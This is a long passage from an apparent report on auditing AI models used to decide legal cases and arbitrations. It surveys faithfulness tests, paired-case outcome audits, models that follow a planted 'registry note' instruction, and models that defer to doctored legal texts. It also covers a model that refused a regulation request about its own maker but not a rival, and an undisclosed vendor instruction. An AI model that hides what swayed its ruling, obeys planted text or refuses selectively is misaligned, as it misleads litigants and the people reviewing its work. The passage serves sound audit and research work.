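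Hints that lead to the right answer may be the hardest to detect. Young cites a logic-puzzle experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The letterhead in the deposit case is like a helpful hint because it pushes the model towards the legally correct ruling.

### The disclosure rate

A disclosure rate is the share of influenced rulings whose reasons mention the influence. Suppose an auditor adds an irrelevant detail, such as the tenant's job as a schoolteacher, to 200 case files, and it changes 30 of the rulings. If the reasons mention her job in 3 of those 30, the disclosure rate is 10%. The other 170 rulings are excluded because there was no influence to disclose. With 30 influenced rulings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

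A model could reach a rate of 100% by mentioning the tenant's job in every ruling, so the auditor also has to count false mentions. Suppose the model mentions the job in 17 of the 170 rulings that the job didn't change. That is also 10%, so a reader can't use a mention to judge whether the job mattered.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, combine the two counts in one score, balanced accuracy. It is the average of the share of influential factors that the model credits and the share of harmless factors that it leaves uncredited. In the example, it is (0.10 + 0.90)/2 = 0.50, the same as random guessing.

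Zhou and colleagues gave eleven leading models factual questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told the models to name anything their answer relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as harmless if the model rejected it or gave the suggested answer in at least three reruns. They dropped the cases in between.

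Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 credited 55%, but it also credited 23% of the harmless ones. GPT-5 mini credited 71% of influential suggestions and 65% of harmless ones. No model's balanced accuracy exceeded 0.66. OpenAI has since released newer models.

Zhou and colleagues trained four small models on their own answers, with the final statement corrected to match the reruns, and raised their scores on users' suggestions to between 0.85 and 0.90. When one of the models was instead taught to acknowledge the influence in its working text, its final statement was no better than chance. The improvement carried over only partly to other kinds of information. It was slight or absent for notes in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model and would probably contain a court's instructions too. Zhou and colleagues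 recommend using such statements to supplement reruns, not replace them.

Courts can't rely on developers to publish comparable figures. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different measures, and Google DeepMind doesn't report results systematically in its safety framework reports.

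Model explanations can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether an explanation of one answer helps another model predict how the first will answer related questions. The explanations helped for every model tested, and the best ones corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is compatible with the hint experiments, because an explanation that cites the 30-day deadline may help a landlord predict most deposit rulings and still omit the letterhead that decided his own case.

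### Removing a source and rerunning the case

A citation makes a narrower claim than a whole explanation does. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls a citation faithful only if the model received the source and the source affected the statement that cites it. A court can test this in four steps:

1. Fix the model version, the instructions and the case papers, and save the passages the model received.
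2. Run the case 100 times with all the passages and count how often each side wins.
3. Delete one cited source and run the case another 100 times.
4. Put an irrelevant source of similar length in its place and run the case again, to check that the gap itself made no difference.

If the tenant wins 90 times with the appeal decision and 88 times without it, the difference could easily be chance, so the test gives no evidence that the decision mattered. If she wins only 45 times without it, the model relied on it heavily.

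A source can matter even when removing it changes nothing. The statute and the appeal decision might each be enough for the model to find that the landlord was late, so the result changes only when both are missing. With ten sources, testing every pair takes 45 runs, compared with ten for single removals. Deleting a famous decision may also fail to remove its influence, because the model may have learned it in training. The auditor can then change the source's text instead, for example by making the appeal decision allow a late list with a good excuse. If the ruling still applies the deadline without exceptions, the model is probably not following the text it received.

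*ProvenAI* (2026) gives an example of how the documents a model cites can differ from those that influence its answer. The model was given ten documents and asked whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited the right two documents. Removing one of those two had little effect, but removing any of seven uncited documents changed the answer's text or its citations. This is only one question, and a change in text or citations is a weaker effect than a change from yes to no.

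Larger tests also find inputs that influence a model's answer without being reflected in its reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) removed news articles one at a time from the material given to a small forecasting model. In 460 cases the forecast moved by more than five percentage points, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs.

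Asking a model which source mattered most is no substitute for removing sources and checking how its decision changes. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-70B could name the document whose removal would affect its decision most. The model's answer matched the result of the removal test on 26% of 200 questions.

### Tests on legal tasks

Most hint experiments use trivia or exam questions. *Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested legal tasks. It kept the facts of each case the same, changed the legal authority, and checked whether the verdict changed. For example, the model might have to decide whether prison staff who read a detainee's medical letters violated the right to private life, and then whether the same facts violated the ban on torture.

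| Task | What changed | Share of verdicts that changed, by model |
|---|---|---|
| European human rights cases | The Convention article | 31% to 59% |
| US Supreme Court cases | The area of law | 30% to 77% |
| Confidentiality agreements | The contractual obligation | 43% to 50% |
| Choosing a US precedent's holding | The name of the cited case | 0% to 22% |

The seven open-weight models were instructed to name the correct authority, and they did so in 67% to 100% of their answers. Naming an authority is therefore weak evidence that the verdict depended on it.

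The models may have applied the law in some of the remaining cases, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither, and then the verdict should stay the same. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the two correct answers differ, which left 12 cases per model for the confidentiality agreements. A model that applied the right clause correctly would have changed its answer every time, but the models did so in only 50% to 67% of these cases.

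The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret, because Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of the cited case with "Doe v. Roe" but left the surrounding text alone. If that text already contained the rule, a careful lawyer would have given the same answer too. The experiments are small, with about 30 cases per model and task. In the human rights cases, just rewording the question changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, so some of the apparent sensitivity to law is ordinary instability.

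The same study planted a false "registry note" in the facts of human rights cases, with an instruction to find a violation. Five models found one 73% to 96% of the time, but they often would have done so without the note, which changed the verdict in only 19% to 41% of cases. The second range better measures the note's influence, and it is high enough that courts should check case papers for hidden instructions.

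### Explanations that lawyers rate highly

Other legal studies measure whether people like an explanation. *Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) presents a system that predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals. Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four models. The best model, GPT-4o mini, averaged 4.57 out of 5 for clarity, 4.96 for linking the facts to the outcome, and 4.37 for usefulness.

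These ratings contain almost no information about faithfulness. Vichara works from the record of a decided case, extracts the court's own ruling and compares it with what the appellant wanted. A model then receives the predicted outcome and the material it needs to write an explanation, so the explanation can't have produced the outcome.

The researchers could ask the model to justify the opposite outcome in the same appeal, and have the advocates rate that explanation too. If both explanations scored above 4, the ratings would mainly reflect how well the model can argue for any result.

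Rawal and colleagues also compared word-importance scores for predicted appeal outcomes with the passages that human annotators had marked as important. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random scores got 0.47, their own method scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. A method that correctly showed a model's reliance on the letterhead would lose points on this test, because no annotator would mark the letterhead as important.

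Researchers can also remove a source without measuring whether the outcome changes. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), removing the statute search lowered the total quality score from 5.47 to 5.09. This suggests that statutes improve the simulated rulings, but the score doesn't measure whether the winning party changed.

### Argument structures

Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that argument structures suit law better than other kinds of explanation. Legal rules have exceptions, parties dispute them, and courts weigh values against each other. Unlike a list of important words, a structure of claims and objections can represent all of this.

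The software needs only two rules to compute a result. It accepts an argument if it has rejected every argument that attacks it, and rejects an argument if an accepted one attacks it. Suppose the student-housing rule gives landlords 45 days, and the deposit file contains three arguments:

- A: The landlord must repay the deposit because he sent the list after 30 days.
- B: The 45-day deadline for student housing applies instead. This attacks A.
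- C: The tenant is not a student. This attacks B.

Nothing attacks C, so the software accepts it. It therefore rejects B and accepts A, and the tenant wins. If the landlord then produces her university enrolment certificate, this adds a fourth argument, D, which attacks C. The software accepts D, rejects C, accepts B and rejects A, so the tenant's claim based on the 30-day deadline fails.

This helps litigants. The landlord can find the exact step to attack and work out what the result would be if he succeeded, which is rarely so clear from a page of fluent prose. Prajescu and Confalonieri list testing in real courts as future work, so the claim that such structures suit law best rests mainly on the structures' resemblance to legal argument.

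Despite the resemblance, the structure is faithful only if the software computes the outcome from it, as in the example. If a language model decides the case and then draws a diagram of arguments, the diagram is another form of written reasoning. An auditor can check whether the outcome depends on the diagram by deleting C and seeing whether the tenant loses.

Even then, a language model that fills in the structure might include argument C when the tenant's letter has a law firm's letterhead and omit it when the same letter is on plain paper. The computation would be correct both times but produce different winners. The auditor therefore needs to test the step that extracts the arguments on paired cases.

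### Models built to be interpretable

A system that applies published rules or a short formula avoids much of this trouble, because anyone with the same inputs can run it and compare the results. Young describes a version for language models, called Faithful CoT, in which the model translates a question into code and a computer runs the code to get the answer. He notes that this doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can translate into code.

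A vendor may also explain a complicated model with a simple one that imitates it. The explanations then describe the simple model faithfully, but not necessarily the complicated one. Rawal and colleagues found that such explanations can change depending on which imitation is chosen. A court should ask which of the two models decides the cases.

Another design limits what the model can use. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) has a model explain its input first and then answer a reduced version of the question. The method alone barely changed one model's score on a measure of faithfulness, from 0.780 to 0.786. Combining it with a technique that splits the question into parts raised the score to 0.890, but the margins of error were wide enough that the gain may be due to chance. A court can apply the same idea more simply by removing letterheads and other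 irrelevant details before the model receives the file, so that they can't influence the ruling.

### Inside the model

All these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Researchers with access to its internal numbers can also look for signs of a decision before the model has written one. In their legal experiments, Sadhu and colleagues converted the model's internal state at the end of each sentence of reasoning into a score for each possible verdict. They then looked for the point after which the leading verdict no longer changed.

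This method can show when a decision forms. If the verdict settles on the tenant just after the model processes her lawyer's letter, pages before it reaches the deadline, the discussion of the deadline may be a later addition. Young cites other research that found models often settle on an answer early and continue to generate reasoning.

The legal results are less clear. In the human rights cases, no model settled on a verdict before it first named the authority. But the models usually named it in their opening sentence, and the measurements began only at the end of a sentence, so the method might have missed an earlier decision. After settling on a verdict, the six models measured named the authority again in 20% to 70% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues treat these rates as a clue, not proof, because a model can use an authority without repeating its name.

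Finding a verdict in the internal numbers also doesn't show what caused it. To test that, a researcher has to change, partway through the reasoning, the numbers that represent the authority and see whether the verdict changes. Sadhu and colleagues suggest this experiment but haven't run it.

For now, an auditor can use such measurements mainly to decide which paired-case tests to run first. The measurements require access to the model's weights, which a court has if it runs a downloadable model on its own computers. A court that buys access to a closed model would have to negotiate access to the weights in the contract or ask the developer to make the measurements.

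## Testing a model for tendencies it does not state

An auditor without access to a model's internal numbers can still study its rulings as a group. In an outcome audit, the auditor ignores the stated reasons, runs paired-case tests on many cases and compares how often each side wins. This measures how much an influence affects the rulings, whereas planted-hint experiments check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. An outcome audit can also reveal habits of interpretation that no single ruling would show, such as reading every exception narrowly.

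### Features to vary

The deposit case, with its deadline that has no exceptions, allows five simple tests:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | The tenant has just lost her job | The tenant owns three flats |
| Party identity | Her surname is common in the country | Her surname is common in an immigrant group |
| Wording | "Must the landlord repay the deposit?" | "May the landlord keep the deposit?" |
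| Order of argument | The tenant's statement comes first | The landlord's statement comes first |
| Claimed authority | The landlord writes that the delay was short | He adds that courts always excuse short delays |

None of these changes should affect who wins. The auditor also needs to test changes that should reverse the result, such as moving the landlord's list from day 41 to day 20. Otherwise a model that always ruled for the tenant would pass every test.

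*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested models for two biases that could affect sentencing: the "virtuous victim effect" (the tendency to see victims as more moral) and a halo effect from prestige. The models reduced some human biases, a modest gain in fairness, but showed an elevated virtuous victim effect. Results differed considerably between models and between runs, and some models, especially Claude Sonnet 4, occasionally refused to answer. An auditor should count refusals as a separate outcome, because a model that refuses more often for one group of parties treats that group differently, even if its completed rulings look even-handed.

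Wording can interfere with all the other tests. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each in 2,000 different phrasings, and the answers varied. An auditor who describes the unemployed tenant in only one way may therefore be measuring the effect of the phrasing rather than sympathy for the tenant. Writing several versions of each edit is safer.

### How many runs are enough

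A small gap between two versions may be due to chance. If the tenant wins a share p of n runs of one version and a share q of n runs of the other, the standard error of the gap is:

√(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n)

Chance can easily produce a gap smaller than about two standard errors. Suppose the tenant wins 60% of runs when her statement comes first and 50% when the landlord's does. With 100 runs of each version, the standard error is √(0.24/100 + 0.25/100) = 0.07, or seven percentage points, so the ten-point gap is weak evidence that the order matters. With 400 runs of each, the standard error is 3.5 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation for the same gap.

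The auditor should decide in advance how small a gap is worth finding. If the tenant wins half the runs of one version, these numbers give the auditor a four-in-five chance of detecting the gap:

| Gap | Runs of each version |
|---|---|
| 20 percentage points | about 90 |
| 10 percentage points | about 385 |
| 5 percentage points | about 1,560 |
| 2 percentage points | about 9,800 |

Rerunning a few cases many times doesn't replace testing many cases. Suppose an auditor runs ten deposit cases 100 times in each version, and the tenant's success rate rises by six points on average when her statement comes first. If the 1,000 runs of each version are counted as independent, the formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points, so the effect looks real. But if the effect varies from case to case with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the average is 15/√10, or 4.7 points, and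 the six-point rise could be due to chance. Testing forty cases would reduce the standard error to 2.4 points, while more runs of the same ten would barely reduce it.

An auditor who tests 20 features that have no effect on the rulings, using the usual 5% significance threshold, should also expect about one false alarm. To guard against this, the auditor can list the features beforehand and repeat any positive result on new cases.

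### The war-crimes appeal with GPT-4o

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. According to Norton and Rapoport, a US bankruptcy judge and a law professor, the model received the facts, the briefs and summaries of the lower court's opinion and the statute. The experiment has a built-in control because it varies both the precedent, which is legally relevant, and sympathy for the defendant, which isn't.

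GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy, like those of the law students and unlike those of the federal judges.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that Claude drafted and they lightly edited, describes some of the attempts. They asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and in another prompt told it to consider sympathy. The model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

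The experiment changed only the prompts, not the model's design or training, so it can't establish the summary's conclusion that this tendency is "deeply embedded in its architecture". University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a more plausible explanation, which Posner gave in an April 2026 lecture. Models learn from the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, and have no access to the motives behind it. If judges leave sympathy out of their opinions, a model trained on those opinions will learn that sympathy doesn't belong in a legal argument.

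### The car accident with GPT-5

For their second study, *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran used Klerman and Spamann's car accident case. The model had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, under either Wyoming's fixed rule or South Dakota's looser standard.

GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time, under both the rule and the standard. Some other models did not. The human judges had made mistakes even under the clear rule.

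A model with a perfect score may still sometimes depart from the law. If an auditor sees no departures in 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, since a model with that rate has a 5% chance of producing 300 correct rulings. In a court system with 100,000 claims a year, a 1% rate would mean 1,000 wrong rulings. GPT-5 may also have learned about the case in training, since Klerman and Spamann published their experiment before OpenAI released the model, so an auditor should write new cases.

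Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledge that a standard leaves judges some discretion. GPT-5's record under the South Dakota standard therefore shows that it gave the same answer each time to an open-ended test, but does not show that every other answer was wrong.

### Following the law or doing justice

Both studies used a single dispute. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments with about 50,000 decisions on short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a just outcome. The experiments compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges.

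Katz and Zamir found that people balanced law against justice, but the models did not. When instructed to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and they disregarded the legal rules when instructed to decide on the basis of justice. The models' answers also varied far less than people's.

Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected the human participants, but the models mostly reached the same decision regardless. This supports the worry that a duty to give reasons loses part of its value when software writes them.

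The models became somewhat less rigid when Katz and Zamir asked them to consider sympathy for the parties, and when they asked them to predict what judges would decide instead of deciding themselves. Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts. Katz and Zamir's larger number of decisions may explain the difference, since it let them detect smaller effects, though they also used other cases and models. Prompting did not produce human-like balancing in either study.

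*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models as legal decision tools, prompts the model to say how it thinks a US, English or Irish court "should" decide. If a court used "would" instead, it would be asking for a prediction, and the Katz and Zamir results suggest that some rulings would change.

### Whether strict formalism is a virtue

Formalism here means applying the legal rule regardless of sympathy or whether the result seems fair. This is attractive in a court because parties can predict the outcome, appealing defendants get no advantage, and elected legislators decide what the rule is.

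Posner and Saran nevertheless consider GPT-4o the worse judge. They argue, in a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad outcome. They also point out that GPT-4o decided much like the students, so anyone who prefers its decisions must think that students judge better than professionals.

This argument is weaker than it sounds, because professionals can be better judges overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's biography, which is the only aspect of judging the experiment tested. To show that the judges' departures were wise, one would have to explain why the more sympathetic defendant deserved a different ruling on the same legal issue, and the judges' written reasons give no such explanation.

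Norton describes a way to combine formalism with candour. If binding law compels a result she dislikes, she says, "I will hold my nose and do it." She may then explain her disagreement in a footnote or urge the higher court to reconsider. A builder could have an AI adjudicator add a similar note whenever a rule produces an unusually harsh result. The ruling would still follow the law, but the note would alert the judge reviewing the draft to the harshness.

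Without such a note, strict formalism is an undisclosed interpretive commitment. Lawyers disagree about how much weight a court should give a weak precedent, or how freely it should use a standard. A model that resolves these questions the same way in every case has in effect adopted a legal philosophy, and a litigant who reads that "the precedent requires this result" won't learn that another philosophy would have allowed a different result. In the Katz and Zamir experiments, the instruction determined which philosophy the model applied, so whoever writes the prompt chooses the philosophy for every litigant.

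Models from different companies can also have opposite tendencies. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI’s Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arises and damages would fully compensate the other party. Some legal economists defend such a breach as efficient, while others think people should keep their promises. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breach 100% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. The systems were giving advice, not deciding lawsuits, but a court that used either model to assess whether a breach was reasonable would have reason to worry about the model's tendency.

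Instructions may not remove a commitment of this kind. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim on moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which saving several people means sacrificing one. GPT-4 favoured the best overall consequences and essentially ignored an instruction to decide by moral duties instead. The later o3-mini followed that instruction but did not balance duties against consequences when told to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human participants. Companies have since released newer versions of most of these models, so a court needs to audit the version it uses.

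### False sources that look official

A party can assert that the law is on its side, and a faulty database can supply a provision no longer in force. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to false legal sources, using 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Each question had one correct answer and three wrong ones.

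Seven models answered from memory, then with the two real documents, and then with altered copies. The alterations changed dates, the scope of a provision or the relationship between provisions, or added distracting information, without ever stating the wrong answer. The prompt allowed the models to disregard material that seemed misleading. Four of the models scored as follows:

| Model | From memory | With real documents | With altered documents |
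|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Three of these models scored lower than that with the altered documents, so the false text led them to particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. Changes in the law over time were especially easy to falsify. When a later act implicitly repealed an earlier one, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 98.8% of the time with the real documents and 4.7% with the altered ones.

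Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models defer more to false authority and that models are more vulnerable to it in law than in medicine. Their figures only partly support these claims. With altered documents, the small version of GPT-OSS scored 13.7%, almost the same as the large version, and the larger Qwen model resisted slightly better than the smaller one. In a parallel test with altered medical texts, four of the seven models did worse than in law.

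Some of this deference is sensible. Laws change, so a model given what looks like the official text of a regulation should usually follow it over its memory. A judge with a doctored statute book would make mistakes too. The results are mainly a reason for the court to control its own legal library and check its texts against the official publication.

An outcome audit can test the more worrying kind of deference. The auditor gives the model two versions of a case, one in which the landlord's letter falsely states that courts always excuse short delays and one in which it doesn't. A model should treat a party's statement about the law as an argument to check. If the landlord wins more often when he makes the statement, the model is giving him credit for asserting it.

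Multiple-choice scores can also overstate a model's legal knowledge. Molfetta and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the answer options from three sets of legal exam questions without the questions themselves, and it still chose correctly 65% of the time on average. The options evidently contained clues. Audits that require a ruling on a full case file avoid this problem.

### Judge Newsom's proposal

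Some judges would ask a language model what a single word means but rule on the case themselves. In Snell v. United Specialty Insurance (2024), a US federal appeals court considered whether an insurance policy covering "landscaping" applied to installing an in-ground trampoline. Judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionaries inconclusive and asked chatbots. Their answers didn't decide the case, but in a separate opinion he proposed that judges consider using such models as one tool among several.

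Newsom is a textualist, meaning he reads legal texts according to their ordinary meaning when they were written. He reasoned that models learn from vast amounts of everyday language, take context into account and are available to anyone. Advocates also have some survey evidence. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) describes a survey that asked 2,800 English speakers whether things such as buses, bicycles and ambulances are vehicles. The results from two ways of using language models correlated significantly with the answers.

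According to Harvard Law School, Newsom said at a Harvard event that judges shouldn't ask ChatGPT to decide the very issue before the court. This limit on his proposal can be hard to keep. If a dispute depends on whether a trampoline is landscaping, the meaning of "landscaping" nearly decides the case.

Pruss and Allen assume for the sake of argument that a model could accurately predict what ordinary people think, and they still object. Their example is a sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". Under a dictionary definition of a vehicle as a means of carrying something, the sign would ban baby strollers, while a reader who considers the rule's purpose would allow them. Pruss and Allen argue that deciding which kind of meaning counts is a choice about values, which a more accurate prediction can't settle. They also argue that an estimate of popular opinion doesn't make a ruling democratic.

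Judges have the same freedom with dictionaries. In 2022, a Florida judge struck down a mask mandate on public transport partly by choosing one of two dictionary meanings of "sanitation". The objection still undermines the claim that a model would replace the judge's discretion with an objective fact, but it doesn't show that models are worse than the tools judges already use.

Whose opinion the model predicts may also matter. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) studies whether chatbots match people's judgments about what is reasonable, and notes that many scholars expect these judgments to vary between demographic groups. If they do, a model's single "ordinary" answer reflects either one group's judgment or an average across groups.

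### Unstable answers

Carissa Chen, a doctoral student at Harvard, asked 16 commercial models 100 questions from past disputes about ordinary meaning, using more than 800,000 queries. According to Harvard Law School, she found that the answers changed over time and with irrelevant context. For example, telling a model that red is the best colour in the world influenced its answer when asked whether a tomato is a vegetable.

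Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, find the same fragility in Newsom's own queries. They blame the ordinary chat window, which shows one answer from one model and hides how much answers vary. They also suspect that judges will consult models mostly in hard cases, where the models are more likely to fail.

Newsom took more care in a later case, United States v. Deleon, about whether a robber who threatens someone at gunpoint has "physically restrained" them. He collected several answers from several models and looked for what they had in common. According to Reason (2025), a judge in Washington, D.C., used a model in Ross v. United States to test his view that the danger to a dog named Cinnamon was common knowledge. He gave it the facts of that case and of an earlier one, in which the owner had left a German shepherd outside in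 the cold. This resembles a paired-case test, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show which fact mattered.

### Vendors' choices

*Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) argues that commercial models reflect their makers' decisions as much as they reflect ordinary language. After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, often with examples from a small group of researchers and contractors or from other models. Developers also add standing instructions and filters. At one point, xAI's Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company said an employee had added it without asking.

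Curl and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o3-mini for existing legislation that could inspire a law aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they named OpenAI's competitor Anthropic instead, the model suggested the EU's Digital Markets Act. They don't report how often they repeated the requests, so chance may explain the difference. But a court with a technology company among its litigants should run this test, repeating it enough times to check for this.

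Defenders of judges' use of AI compare a model to a law clerk, who also helps with research and drafting. Curl and colleagues reply that judges choose and employ their clerks, while a vendor controls its model and can change it at any time.

### What publishing the prompts and outputs would cure

A court could publish its prompts, the model version and the output of every run. Readers could then see whether the judge had asked a leading question, and the losing party could try a neutral wording. But a judge who tries ten prompts and publishes only the one that gave a convenient answer misleads everyone who relies on it. The court should log every query automatically, or commit to a prompt before anyone sees a result. Nielsen and colleagues point to open-source software that can archive prompts and display many outputs side by side.

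Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how firm its answer is. If it classifies the trampoline as landscaping in 52 runs out of 100, a judge who asks only once gets something close to a coin toss. Posner said in his lecture that he wanted a human to make the toss in such cases, because people could then argue about it.

But consistency doesn't show that an answer is correct or neutral. GPT-5's advice to break the contract would have looked completely reliable in 100 published outputs, and only a comparison with another model would have revealed that it reflected a disputed view. Chen suggests that agreement across models, prompts and test conditions may identify words whose meaning is clear. Such agreement is useful evidence, though models trained on much the same text may share mistakes.

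Others can use the version number to repeat the test only while the vendor keeps that version available. A court that runs a downloadable model can store a copy, but a court that rents a closed one needs a contract that guarantees access for as long as parties can appeal. Even then, the version number doesn't reveal the vendor's standing instructions, filters or training data. An outcome audit can detect some of their effects without access to them, but only for the features the auditor thought to vary.

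Martin (2026), in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, proposes a secure test environment, controlled by the judiciary, where judges could try out the leading models. It would also suit outcome audits, because the court could use realistic files without sending them to a vendor's public website. Realistic files also reduce the risk that a model detects the test and responds differently than it would in a real case. The court should then compare the audit with the model's rulings in actual disputes, and investigate if parties with lawyers win much more often in those disputes than the audit predicted.

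## Human review, contestation and the systems in use

An outcome audit describes how a model decides many cases, but someone who has lost a case needs to know what the machine did in it, what the human reviewer changed and how to challenge the result. How much they can find out depends on the court's or arbitration body's procedure.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

In arbitration, the parties agree that a private decision-maker will settle their dispute instead of a court. The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator opened on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it. The association trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only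 Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Gowling WLG puts the number of awards at more than 1,500.

The American Arbitration Association describes a procedure with six main steps:

1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal authorities.
2. The system summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The system summarises the whole case, including the key issues and a timeline. The parties can comment, and the human arbitrator receives their comments.
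4. The system prepares an analysis of each key issue, and the arbitrator gives it feedback.
5. The system drafts a proposed award. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* adds that the draft cites the record, meaning the documents in the case.
6. The arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it as needed, and issues the award.

| The parties see | The parties don't see |
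|---|---|
| The summaries of their own submissions | The analyses of the key issues |
| The case summary, list of issues and timeline | The draft award |
| The final award and the arbitrator's name | What the arbitrator changed in the draft |

The association says this is "not a black box", because the parties check the summaries. That is a fair description of how the facts are handled. In the deposit case, checking the summary would let the landlord correct the date of his list before anyone ruled on it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel suggests in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) that the process may even be more transparent than ordinary arbitration, where the parties often don't learn how the arbitrator understood their case until they receive the award.

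But the step from the facts to the result takes place in the analyses and the draft, which the parties never see. A party who reads the final award can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

Citations to the record also don't reveal what the system learned from past awards. Gorer (2026) points out in *AI Arbitration* that the training data may be selective because awards are often confidential, and that a system trained on awards that favoured certain contract clauses may continue to favour them. A contractor who lost for this reason would not learn this from the award. The American Arbitration Association says in *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* that it continuously monitors performance. If it published the results, along with paired-case tests on the clauses that matter most, outsiders could look for such a tendency.

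### Case numbers and savings

The association advertises resolution times 20–25% shorter and costs 35–45% lower than in its traditional procedure. These are its own figures, and in October 2025, before the service opened, it attributed similar ones to "early testing". In February 2026 it told Bloomberg Government that a case could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40–50%, about twice what it advertises.

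According to Quinn Emanuel, the AI Arbitrator had not issued an award by March 2026, partly because both parties have to consent. The figures published up to then therefore can't describe completed cases.

The outside commentary discusses the design but reports no results. The law firm Travers Smith thinks parties would want to know whether human arbitrators confirm or overturn the machine's decisions. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), a study with the legal research company Jus Mundi, found that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. The title suggests that experience creates trust, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to use it, and neither explanation would show that the trust is justified.

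The association also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same technology to give one party a non-binding forecast before filing. A lawyer could use it for a rough paired-case test. But it works from one side's papers, so a tendency found this way might disappear once the other side replies.

### Arbitrus.ai

Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, propose private arbitration with no human decision-maker. Their system, Arbitrus.ai, would charge a flat $10,000, compared with a present cost they estimate at $100,000. The saving looks smaller for claims below $75,000, for which they estimate that an efficient human arbitrator would charge $10,500 and say Arbitrus.ai could do the work for half that.

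Three researchers tested the system on 100 hypothetical disputes and reported no invented sources, no incomplete answers and two sources that didn't support the text. Two of the three run the company that sells the product, and they graded its opinions themselves. The headline results are also weak evidence of whether the right party won.

The proposal grew out of an imagined legal system called Judge.ai, in which people could ask whether a planned action is legal under a statute and receive an answer that would bind the later ruling. No ordinary court offers that kind of transparency. Arbitrus.ai doesn't either, because advising one party in advance might count as partiality under the Federal Arbitration Act. Binding advance answers would also require a model that gives the same answer however someone phrases the question, and the experiments on word meanings show that commercial models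 have been far from doing so.

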